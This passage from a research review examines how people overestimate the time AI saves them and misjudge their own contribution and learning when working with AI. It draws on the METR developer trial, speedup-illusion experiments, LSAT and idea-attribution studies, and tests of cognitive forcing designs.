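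where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is *e*^*β* − 1. Including the forecast allows for the fact that some tasks were harder than others. A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

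The developers could forecast task times moderately well in general, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But their estimates of how much time it would save were very poorly calibrated.

### Where the time went

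Most developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled what they were doing roughly every ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle a little more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

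The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often read, tested or edited one before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then deleted everything and solved it without AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay. The fifth reason was the developers' optimism about AI. Because using AI was optional, they could have stopped if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Their mistaken belief that it saved time may therefore have caused some of the slowdown.

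The researchers found evidence against six other possible reasons for the slowdown, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and the use of models that were outdated at the time. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. One of these was that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour of forecast work, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. If they did produce more, the slowdown overstates how much AI reduced their productivity. However, the slowdown was smaller among developers who said AI had expanded their tasks. The study had only 16 developers, so these comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

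Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI reduced the effort, though one noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Reduced effort could explain why they chose a slower tool, but not why they thought it was faster.

### Which time did they get wrong?

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% could have made either of two mistakes. She may have misjudged the elapsed time, thinking that the task took only 80 minutes. Or she may know that it took 119 minutes but overestimate the counterfactual time, thinking that the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI (119 is about 80% of 149).

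The second mistake is more likely, because the measured slowdown comes from hours that the developers reported themselves. Where recordings were available, the reported hours implied a slowdown of 24%, and the length of the recordings implied 25%. On average, the developers had reported about the right times, even though those times contradicted what they believed.

Accurate records don't prove that the developers had an accurate sense of time, since they could have read the length off the recording. Some reports must have been less accurate than others, because the researchers excluded recordings from the breakdown of activities if their length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, and a developer might have answered from a general impression without looking at the records. A distorted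 sense of time may therefore have contributed to the results, but they can be explained without it.

Even a developer who checked her records would have had trouble detecting the slowdown. She had about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and never did the same task both ways. The standard deviation of task length was also roughly two thirds of the average. If one developer's tasks vary that much and AI adds 19% to the time they take, her AI tasks will still be shorter on average about 30% of the time by chance. The researchers could detect the slowdown only by pooling all 246 tasks and adjusting for their difficulty.

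Developers had such weak evidence from their own work that it was fairly reasonable for them to stay close to their initial belief. Their average estimate moved only from 24% to 20%. The main error was the initial belief, which experts in two fields shared.

### Tasks that take a minute or two

It should be easier to judge time on a task so simple that everyone knows how long it takes. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a paragraph. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o. They use the term *speedup illusion* for the belief that AI saves more time than it does, or

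expected time without AI − expected time with AI > actual time without AI − actual time with AI.

In the second study, 600 people forecast how much time and effort the tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people, including 307 of the forecasters, to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot. Effort ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected seconds | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
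| Actual seconds | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Expected effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People forecast their unaided time well, but work with AI took twice as long as they expected. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be chance. On the easier half of the tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. Some of the harder tasks went faster with AI, which saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review, for example, and 81 seconds on rewriting a rambling paragraph.

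People seem to have overlooked the work of using a chatbot. They expected the whole task to take 43 seconds with AI, but on average they sent their last prompt only after 49 seconds. They then spent another 38 seconds reading the answer and finishing the task. Someone who imagines asking a chatbot for the sum of 27 and 56 may picture the answer appearing at once and forget that she has to type the question.

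Reading the answer can also take longer than people expect. A companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), included a puzzle that asked people to construct an argument with a given logical form. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes on it, but it added nearly two because GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow. The study had 1,237 participants and again found that people predicted their time well without AI and badly with it. It isn't fully independent confirmation, because it used the same design, similar tasks and the same recruitment website, and some people may have taken part in both studies.

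Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove the error. In the companion study, frequent AI users overestimated the saving about as much as people who seldom used it. People expected a smaller saving, only about 11 seconds, when they imagined help from another, highly intelligent participant instead of AI.

The developers in METR's trial and the people in these studies probably made different mistakes. The developers had records of how long their work with AI took, but had to guess how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Yu's participants knew how long simple tasks take without AI, but misjudged how long they take with it. Both groups overestimated the time saved, which fits the definition of the speedup illusion, but a remedy for one mistake may not correct the other. A stopwatch would help someone who thinks a chatbot answers in 43 seconds, but the developers already had records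 of their times.

### Does using AI correct the belief?

In their third study, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, and those who had started alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

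Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop, in which using AI strengthens the belief that it saves time and the belief leads to more use. The shift in belief was small, however, and participants overall still tended to think that easy tasks went faster without AI. The researchers also asked about speed after participants had chosen how to work, so those who had just used the chatbot may have answered to justify that choice. The increase in use could be inertia, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The study lasted one session, which is too short to show whether people would have judged speed more accurately with more practice.

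The first study found that people use AI more than they expect to. Participants chose it for 47% of tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer it for only 33%. Almost nobody in that group said they would use AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 21% of participants used it for this. Some of the gap may be due to convenience, since the chatbot was right below the answer box. A single prompt also counted as using AI, even if someone was only curious or wanted to check an answer.

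### Does easier work seem shorter?

In the companion paper, Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. In that study, AI lowered people's effort ratings by 0.61 points but didn't reliably reduce the time they took. Writing a prompt and waiting for the reply might feel so easy that people assume it is also quick. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

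The larger study contradicts the simplest explanation, that people misjudge the time because they misjudge the effort. People overestimated the effort of working alone but judged the effort with AI correctly. They were also right about how long the work would take alone, but greatly underestimated how long it would take with AI. In the third study, using AI changed people's beliefs about time without clearly changing their beliefs about effort.

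A subtler version fits better. People may judge the effort with AI correctly but assume that time falls in the same proportion. If we treat the lowest rating, 1, as no effort, people expected a task to take 0.76 points of effort with AI, or 46% of the 1.66 points without it. The same proportion of 99 seconds is about 45 seconds, close to their actual forecast of 43.3. In reality, effort fell to 54% of its unaided level, but time fell only to 92%. The match with the forecast could be a coincidence, and it depends on treating a rating of 1 as zero effort.

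Yu and colleagues also varied whether people forecast effort or time first. Those who forecast effort first expected unaided work to take about nine seconds longer than the others did, while their forecasts for assisted work were almost the same. Thinking about effort may therefore affect forecasts of time, but the effect looks small next to the 56 seconds people expected to save with AI.

There is little evidence that professionals estimate the time AI saves them simply from how easy the work felt. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them a median of ten hours in the previous week. If they had based their estimates on ease, those whose mental load had fallen most should have reported the largest savings, but the correlation between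 reduced mental load and reported savings was only 0.11. Nearly a third said that agents had increased their mental load, and one wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

People can also like a tool without believing it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34. None of these surveys measured the time people actually saved, so they can't show whether the people who found AI easiest misjudged their savings the most.

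### Mental load, waiting and interruptions

Psychologists' findings on how long activities seem to last don't all suggest that work with AI should seem faster than it is. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Richard Block, Peter Hancock and Dan Zakay found that mentally demanding tasks seem shorter if people know in advance that they will have to judge the time, but longer if they learn this only afterwards. The first effect presumably occurs because a demanding task leaves people less attention for the passing of time.

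If AI makes work less demanding, the work should therefore seem longer to people who are tracking time and shorter to people who aren't. METR's developers knew they had to report their hours, so this research gives no clear reason to expect their work with AI to seem short. It gives more reason to expect that effect in an employee who fills in an unexpected survey about the past week.

Yu and colleagues also cite a finding that perceived duration grows with the logarithm of actual duration. On such a scale, the difference between 100 and 119 minutes would feel small, which could help explain why developers didn't notice it. But a logarithmic scale couldn't make 119 minutes seem shorter than 100.

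Waiting for AI could make the work seem either longer or shorter than it is. A developer who watches an agent run has little to notice except the time, so the wait may seem long. If she reads her email instead, she may not count the wait at all. But people in these experiments waited too little for this to matter much. Waiting took about 4% of the developers' time when they could use AI, and GPT-4o answered in about three seconds in the companion study.

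Interruptions may matter more now that agents work for long periods and stop to ask questions. Suppose a developer is writing a design document when an agent interrupts her with a question. She answers it in two minutes but takes another ten to recover her train of thought. She may count those ten minutes as time spent on the document, and so underestimate how much of her time the agent takes. The experiments didn't measure this effect.

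All of this research also concerns time that people have experienced. Yu's participants forecast how long a task would take before anyone in their sample had done it for the study, so a distorted sense of time can't directly explain their error. To test that explanation, researchers could time people as they work with AI, then ask them how long the task took and how long it would have taken alone. Someone who gets only the second answer wrong has judged the elapsed time correctly but misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI.

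### What a threefold speed gain can mean

Professionals now report much larger gains than METR's developers did in 2025. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the *value* they produced was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without AI, depending on the question's wording.

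A person can truthfully report working three times as fast with AI while getting far less than three times as much useful work done. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours on a report. With AI, the report takes six hours, and she uses the other two to build an interactive chart that would have taken her 16 hours by hand. Her day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she is working three times as fast. But she would never have spent two days on the chart. If it is worth no more than an extra hour's work on the report, she has produced at most about 1.1 times as much value as before.

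The size of the reported gain also depends heavily on how the question is asked. An engineer at JetBrains who worked 40 hours and reports saving ten implies that the work would have taken 50 hours without AI. That is a speed gain of 1.25 times, far below the threefold gain in METR's survey. The two groups do different work with different tools, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People may find it easier to say "three times as fast" than "I would have needed another 80 hours last week", although the two claims are the same for someone who works 40 hours.

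METR gives some reasons to doubt the largest answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

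The survey didn't measure anyone's speed, so we can't tell how much of the median threefold gain is illusory. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both self-reports and field-experiment results for the same people. The self-reports in that trial were off by about 40 percentage points, but we can't just subtract that error from the new reports, because they concern different tools, tasks and people.

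People's estimates of their own savings may also leave out time that their colleagues lose because of AI. At JetBrains, 55% of those who answered the question had dealt with suspected AI-generated material from colleagues, and they lost a mean of 1.6 hours a week to it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of developers felt they spent less time on development tasks overall, but reviewing was the exception. A developer who produces code twice as fast may be right about how much time she saves, but her reviewers may lose some of that time checking her code.

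People can also underestimate the time AI saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier experiment in which freelance programmers completed a standard, self-contained task. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35% on average. Perhaps people apply the same moderate estimate of how much AI helps to every task. They would then overestimate the saving where AI does badly and underestimate it where AI does very well.

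### Several agents at once

Developers increasingly run several agents at the same time, which makes it unclear what "time spent" means. Suppose a developer gives three agents one task each, and each agent runs for an hour. Each task would have taken her 90 minutes to do herself, for a total of four and a half hours. She spends half the hour instructing the agents and checking their work, and the other half on something unrelated.

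| What counts as her time | Hours | Apparent speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| The running time of every task, added up | 3 | 1.5 times |
| The hour on the clock | 1 | 4.5 times |
| Only the half-hour she spent on the agents | 0.5 | 9 times |

The last figure is reasonable if she did useful work in the other half-hour, and the middle one is better if she only waited. The first counts the same hour three times, but a developer who logs a start and end time for each task will get this figure. Two developers with identical days could therefore report very different savings even if neither has a distorted sense of time. An experiment that has people finish one task before starting the next avoids this confusion, but does not measure the benefit of working in parallel.

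METR (2026) tried another method on 5,305 records of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a person typed something once, however many agents were running. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the same successful work. Dividing this estimate by the time counted gave speed gains of about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest gain had more than two main agents running on average, while the others had between one and one and a half.

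When METR asked several of these people to estimate the gain themselves, all of them gave lower figures than the calculation did. The calculation was probably too high, so the gap doesn't show that they underestimated their speedup. The language model's estimates of the time needed without AI were usually longer than people's, and often off by a factor of two or three. The staff also used AI for work that they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR therefore treats the results as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI's estimates for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also rely on language models to estimate the time without AI, and Epoch gives a similar warning about them. Automatic records can measure how long people spend with AI, but neither the records nor the people themselves can observe how long the work would have taken without it.

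### Are developers faster now?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the original developers 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

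METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they worked on unrelated things while their agents ran.

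Holding back tasks from an experiment can make an accurate belief look like an illusion. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take her two hours each. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves her 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If she holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes only seven, on which AI saves 2 hours out of 14, or 14%. Her estimate that AI saves her a quarter of her time would be right, but it would look exaggerated compared with the experiment's result.

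This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The 2025 trial gives it some support, since AI slowed developers less on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But a developer's refusal to work without AI shows only that she values it. She may be wrong about the time it saves, or mainly want to avoid the effort.

Figures on output also suggest that real gains are possible, though they are harder to interpret than hours. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output there, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. At JetBrains, engineers made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code) in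 weeks when they used twice as much AI as usual, measured by the text that the agents processed. The engineers chose how much AI to use, and they also used it for research and planning, which commit counts leave out.

If Kwa is right, AI can more than double a researcher's output, and someone who reports a threefold gain may be overestimating a benefit that is still very large. That error would matter when deciding how many people to hire or what delivery date to promise, but it would be a poor reason to stop using the tool. The developers METR studied in early 2025 made a worse error, because they were wrong about whether the tool saved them any time at all.

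## Do people credit themselves with what the AI did?

A developer who overestimates how much time AI saves her has misjudged the tool. She can also misjudge her own part in the work, for example by wrongly believing she understands code the AI wrote, or by remembering the AI's idea as her own. These are errors of *metacognition*, a person's monitoring and judgment of their own thinking and performance.

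### Missing signs of difficulty

People can't observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it partly from how the work goes. Suppose an accountant has to decide how to tax an unusual transaction. If she tries one rule, finds that it doesn't fit and hesitates between two others, she learns that her understanding is weak and that she should ask a colleague. If a chatbot gives her the finished answer, she has no failed attempt or hesitation to warn her. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally make people check themselves, and identifies beginners as especially vulnerable.

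Losing these signals should make people worse at judging their own work, but not necessarily overconfident. Someone who knows she never tested her understanding could just as well assume it is poor. She will overrate herself only if she takes the lack of difficulty as a sign of ability.

### Searching the internet

People overrated their understanding long before chatbots existed. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, then had them write out how the devices worked. People then rated their understanding lower. They had apparently mistaken familiarity with the devices for knowledge of how they worked, until they had to explain them.

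Searching the internet seems to strengthen this illusion. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil published nine experiments. People who had looked up explanations online later rated themselves as better able to answer questions on unrelated topics, even when they had found nothing useful. Reading about zippers, for example, wouldn't have taught them about the weather, so the higher ratings can't reflect what they had learned.

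Part of such a gap could arise because people without internet access lose confidence. In two experiments, *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found that a hard quiz lowered how people rated their knowledge, memory and intelligence. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper from memory may feel ignorant, which would make the searchers look overconfident by comparison. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, dealt with this by giving the comparison group the same explanations to read. In four experiments, the searchers still rated their ability to explain higher than the people who had only read did.

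People can also forget that they looked something up. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which people saw 70 questions, 50 of which they had seen before, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Those who had used Google made more mistakes than those who had used Wikipedia, and more often remembered online information as their own knowledge. Google's answers may have come so quickly that people hardly noticed getting them. If so, a chatbot could cause more confusion, since it can also write the sentence containing the fact.

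### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know how well they perform with AI. Online participants attempted 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Those with AI had to send GPT-4o at least one prompt per problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved correctly. The researchers analysed results from 246 people in the first study, all with AI. In the second, they analysed results from 245 people with AI and 207 without it, and promised participants a bonus for accurate estimates.

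| | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The first study had no unaided group, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its results with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research. Those people averaged 9.5 problems, which puts the gain from AI at about 3.5. The study's participants guessed that they would have solved 11.6 alone, so they believed AI had helped them solve 4.9 more.

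This doesn't mean they took credit for the AI's work. They had also guessed before starting that they would solve 11.6 problems alone, so using the AI hadn't changed their opinion of their own ability. They thought ChatGPT by itself would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.7. They may therefore have overestimated their scores mostly because they overrated the AI.

In the second study, the group without AI overestimated its score by about as much as the group with AI. The AI group's estimate was 3.5 problems higher and its actual score 3.6 higher, so comparing the two groups' estimates would have measured AI's benefit almost exactly. Both groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without). The researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group and only five from the AI group, mostly for finishing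 too quickly, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable. Still, the study gives little reason to think that AI made people's self-assessment worse.

The size and direction of the error also depend on the model. Today's models would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so someone who relied on one and still guessed 17 out of 20 would be underestimating their score.

### Weak performers and AI literacy

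In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test overrate themselves most, while the best performers tend to underrate themselves. Some of this Dunning–Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact, because people who were unlucky on a test are more likely to end up in the bottom group, and their estimates will look inflated even if they judged their usual ability correctly.

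Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappears with AI. They base this on a model in which a person with skill *θ* solves a share Φ(*θ*) of the problems and believes that she has solved

Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*),

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive *b* means that people overrate themselves in general. When *σ* is above 1, estimates vary less with skill than they should. The researchers count the effect as present only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1. In the second study, *σ* was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

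Here is what the model predicts for a weak and a strong performer with the second study's estimates of *b* and *σ*.

| | Solves 30% | Solves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Believed share without AI | 56% | 85% |
| Believed share with AI | 54% | 90% |

Even with AI, weak performers overrate themselves by 24 percentage points and strong performers by 10. The raw scores in the first study follow the same pattern. The lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring by 1.7, partly because someone who solves 16 of 20 problems can't overestimate by more than four. It is therefore safer to conclude that AI shrank this gap than that it removed it. The gap shrank mainly because strong performers became more overconfident, so the change is not a sign of better self-knowledge.

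In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.20). They solved no more problems than others did. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the correlations may partly reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with the systems.

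### Whose idea was it?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember what they contributed. They asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain for ideas on eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. Participants wrote each idea in a few words and later expanded it into a sentence. They did each step alone for half of the ideas and with a chatbot for the other half. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its output and could edit it only by deleting text.

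About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Self | 38% | 79% |
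| Self | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had written their own sentence about the AI's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, which is less accurate than random guessing. They also attributed 36% of their own ideas to the AI when it had written the sentence. They seem to have used who wrote the sentence as a clue to who had the idea. The test encouraged this by showing the sentences but not the original ideas.

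If the four combinations are equally common, these figures imply that people claimed about 60% of the ideas as their own when they had produced half. For the sentences, the two kinds of error cancelled out, and people claimed almost exactly half. Zindulka and colleagues also estimated how people guess after forgetting a source, and found a similar asymmetry, with people leaning towards "self" for ideas and "AI" for text.

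Some of the ideas that participants claimed may have been partly their own. A participant could have typed her own suggestion into the chatbot and pasted back its version, which would count as made with AI in the experiment. When the idea is just "resilient infrastructure", the person who works out what that means has arguably done most of the thinking. But participants had little sense of when they were wrong. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work done alone, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

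### Learning with AI

Finished work can also mislead people about what they have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI, but their ability afterwards stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from a research programme at Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers. All had at least a year's experience with Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions.

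The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI. The experiment measured three things that people easily confuse.

| | Result with AI, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Speed | Slightly faster on average, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.39) |
| Tested understanding | 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.01) |
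| Self-rated learning | Lower |

The speed comparison may understate AI's benefit. Four of the 26 people working alone ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit cut short some of the slowest unaided attempts. Some people with AI also spent many minutes writing prompts. The four who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in Trio.

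The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors taught the unaided group how the library works. By the metacognitive account, the errors should also have shown that group what they didn't yet understand. People with AI missed most of that feedback, so they should have overrated their learning.

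On average, the participants who used AI rated their learning lower than the unaided group did, which was correct, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings just after a quiz with questions they couldn't answer. At work, developers usually move on to the next task without such a test, and the study doesn't show what they would believe about their learning then.

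*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is more informative here because it had 704 people predict their scores on a final six-question test. Those who had practised with AI underestimated their scores by about half a question, and those who had practised without it by almost a whole question, although the difference between the groups could be chance. In this study, then, practising with AI didn't make people overestimate their learning. But the earlier study of AI-supported decisions found no correlation between learning and felt competence, which suggests that people may be right about their learning on average even if individuals can't tell whether they have learned much.

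### Errors in either direction

Suppose a market researcher's reports would score 50 out of 100 if she worked alone and 80 with AI, so the tool adds 30 points. If she remembers its best ideas as her own, she may think her reports would have scored 70 without it. She will then credit the tool with only 10 points and perhaps cancel her subscription.

She could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the AI's help. If it runs a statistical analysis for her and the client is pleased, she may wrongly conclude that working with the tool has taught her statistics. She may then agree to defend the analysis in a meeting, or rely on herself to catch mistakes in the next one.

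An employer who sees only the reports can't correct either belief. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, argues that programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same AI-assisted work as those who use it to support practice, though only the second group is building the skill. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker to begin with, but a manager who had seen only their assisted answers would still have overrated them.

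### Rating the person and the tool together

It may be sensible for people to count the tool as part of their ability. An engineer who says she can calculate the load on a beam isn't claiming she can do it without a calculator. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* discusses a similar view of the internet, as a technology that augments people's capacities to acquire and process information. If a professional will always have AI at work, her employer may care more about what she can do with it than what she could do alone.

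This is a good reason not to treat every high self-rating as an illusion. It may explain some of the internet findings, although in one of the 2015 experiments the researchers checked whether people had misunderstood the rating question and concluded that they hadn't. It can't explain the overestimates in the LSAT studies, because Fernandes and colleagues explicitly asked people how many problems they had solved *using the AI*. Participants were rating their joint performance with the tool, and they still overestimated it by almost four problems.

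A professional also can't judge from a joint rating whether the tool is worth its price or whether she would notice its mistakes. Her unaided skill matters less on tasks where the AI is rarely wrong and she rarely improves on its answer. The LSAT problems were partly like this, since people with ChatGPT did slightly worse on average than ChatGPT alone.

Few of these studies tested professionals at their own work. The LSAT participants weren't lawyers solving legal problems, and the people in the memory experiment had no stake in the ideas they produced. Shen and Tamkin came closest by recruiting working programmers, but paid them a flat fee for about an hour's work with a library they didn't need to learn. Professionals remember projects they care about, and colleagues may remind them who suggested what. But they also work with AI for months, which gives them more time to forget. An employer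 could test how well professionals know their own abilities by asking them to predict how they would do on a typical task without AI, and then giving them one.

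## Do warnings, training, feedback and forced checking help?

Such a test could show an employer that its staff misjudge themselves, but not how to correct it. The right remedy depends on the cause. If people trust answers because the answers sound confident, better signals of uncertainty should help. If checking seems like too much work, easier checks or rewards for accuracy should help. If the AI's answer anchors people, they should do better when they answer before seeing it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely a person thinks the AI and she herself are to be right, and on what she stands to gain or lose. A warning may change her opinion of the AI, and a bonus may change what she stands to gain, but neither adds to her knowledge of the subject.

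Each remedy therefore tests a cause, but not decisively. If people catch more errors when they have to answer before seeing the AI's answer, they may have avoided an anchor. But they have also spent longer on the question, and a disagreement between the two answers shows them where to look harder. A failed remedy doesn't rule out the cause either, because the remedy may have been too weak.

A remedy can also look better than it is if researchers count only the wrong answers that people catch, since people who rejected answers at random would still catch some.

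### Answering or waiting first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs intended to make people think before they accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in fields such as medicine and aviation.

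Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer alone first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, and the table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

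| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, people using the forcing designs answered about five more correctly where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. The designs greatly reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI.

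If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the forcing designs would lower accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages, and people may react differently to a better AI. Still, a design that helped with a weak AI may not help with a strong one.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues doesn't show that anchoring caused the errors. They cite earlier work in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision. But their three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, and only one required a first answer. People who waited may have formed an answer in their heads, which would also protect them from an anchor, or they may have thought for longer.

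The wait was long relative to the task. The whole study, including the questionnaires, took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each. A 30-second delay on every question would add 50 minutes to a set of 100.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings were close. On five-point scales, willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate suggestions, and trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Only the difference in perceived complexity was statistically significant (2.95 against 2.64). The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system more caught fewer of its errors. But people may have liked the system less because they caught its errors.

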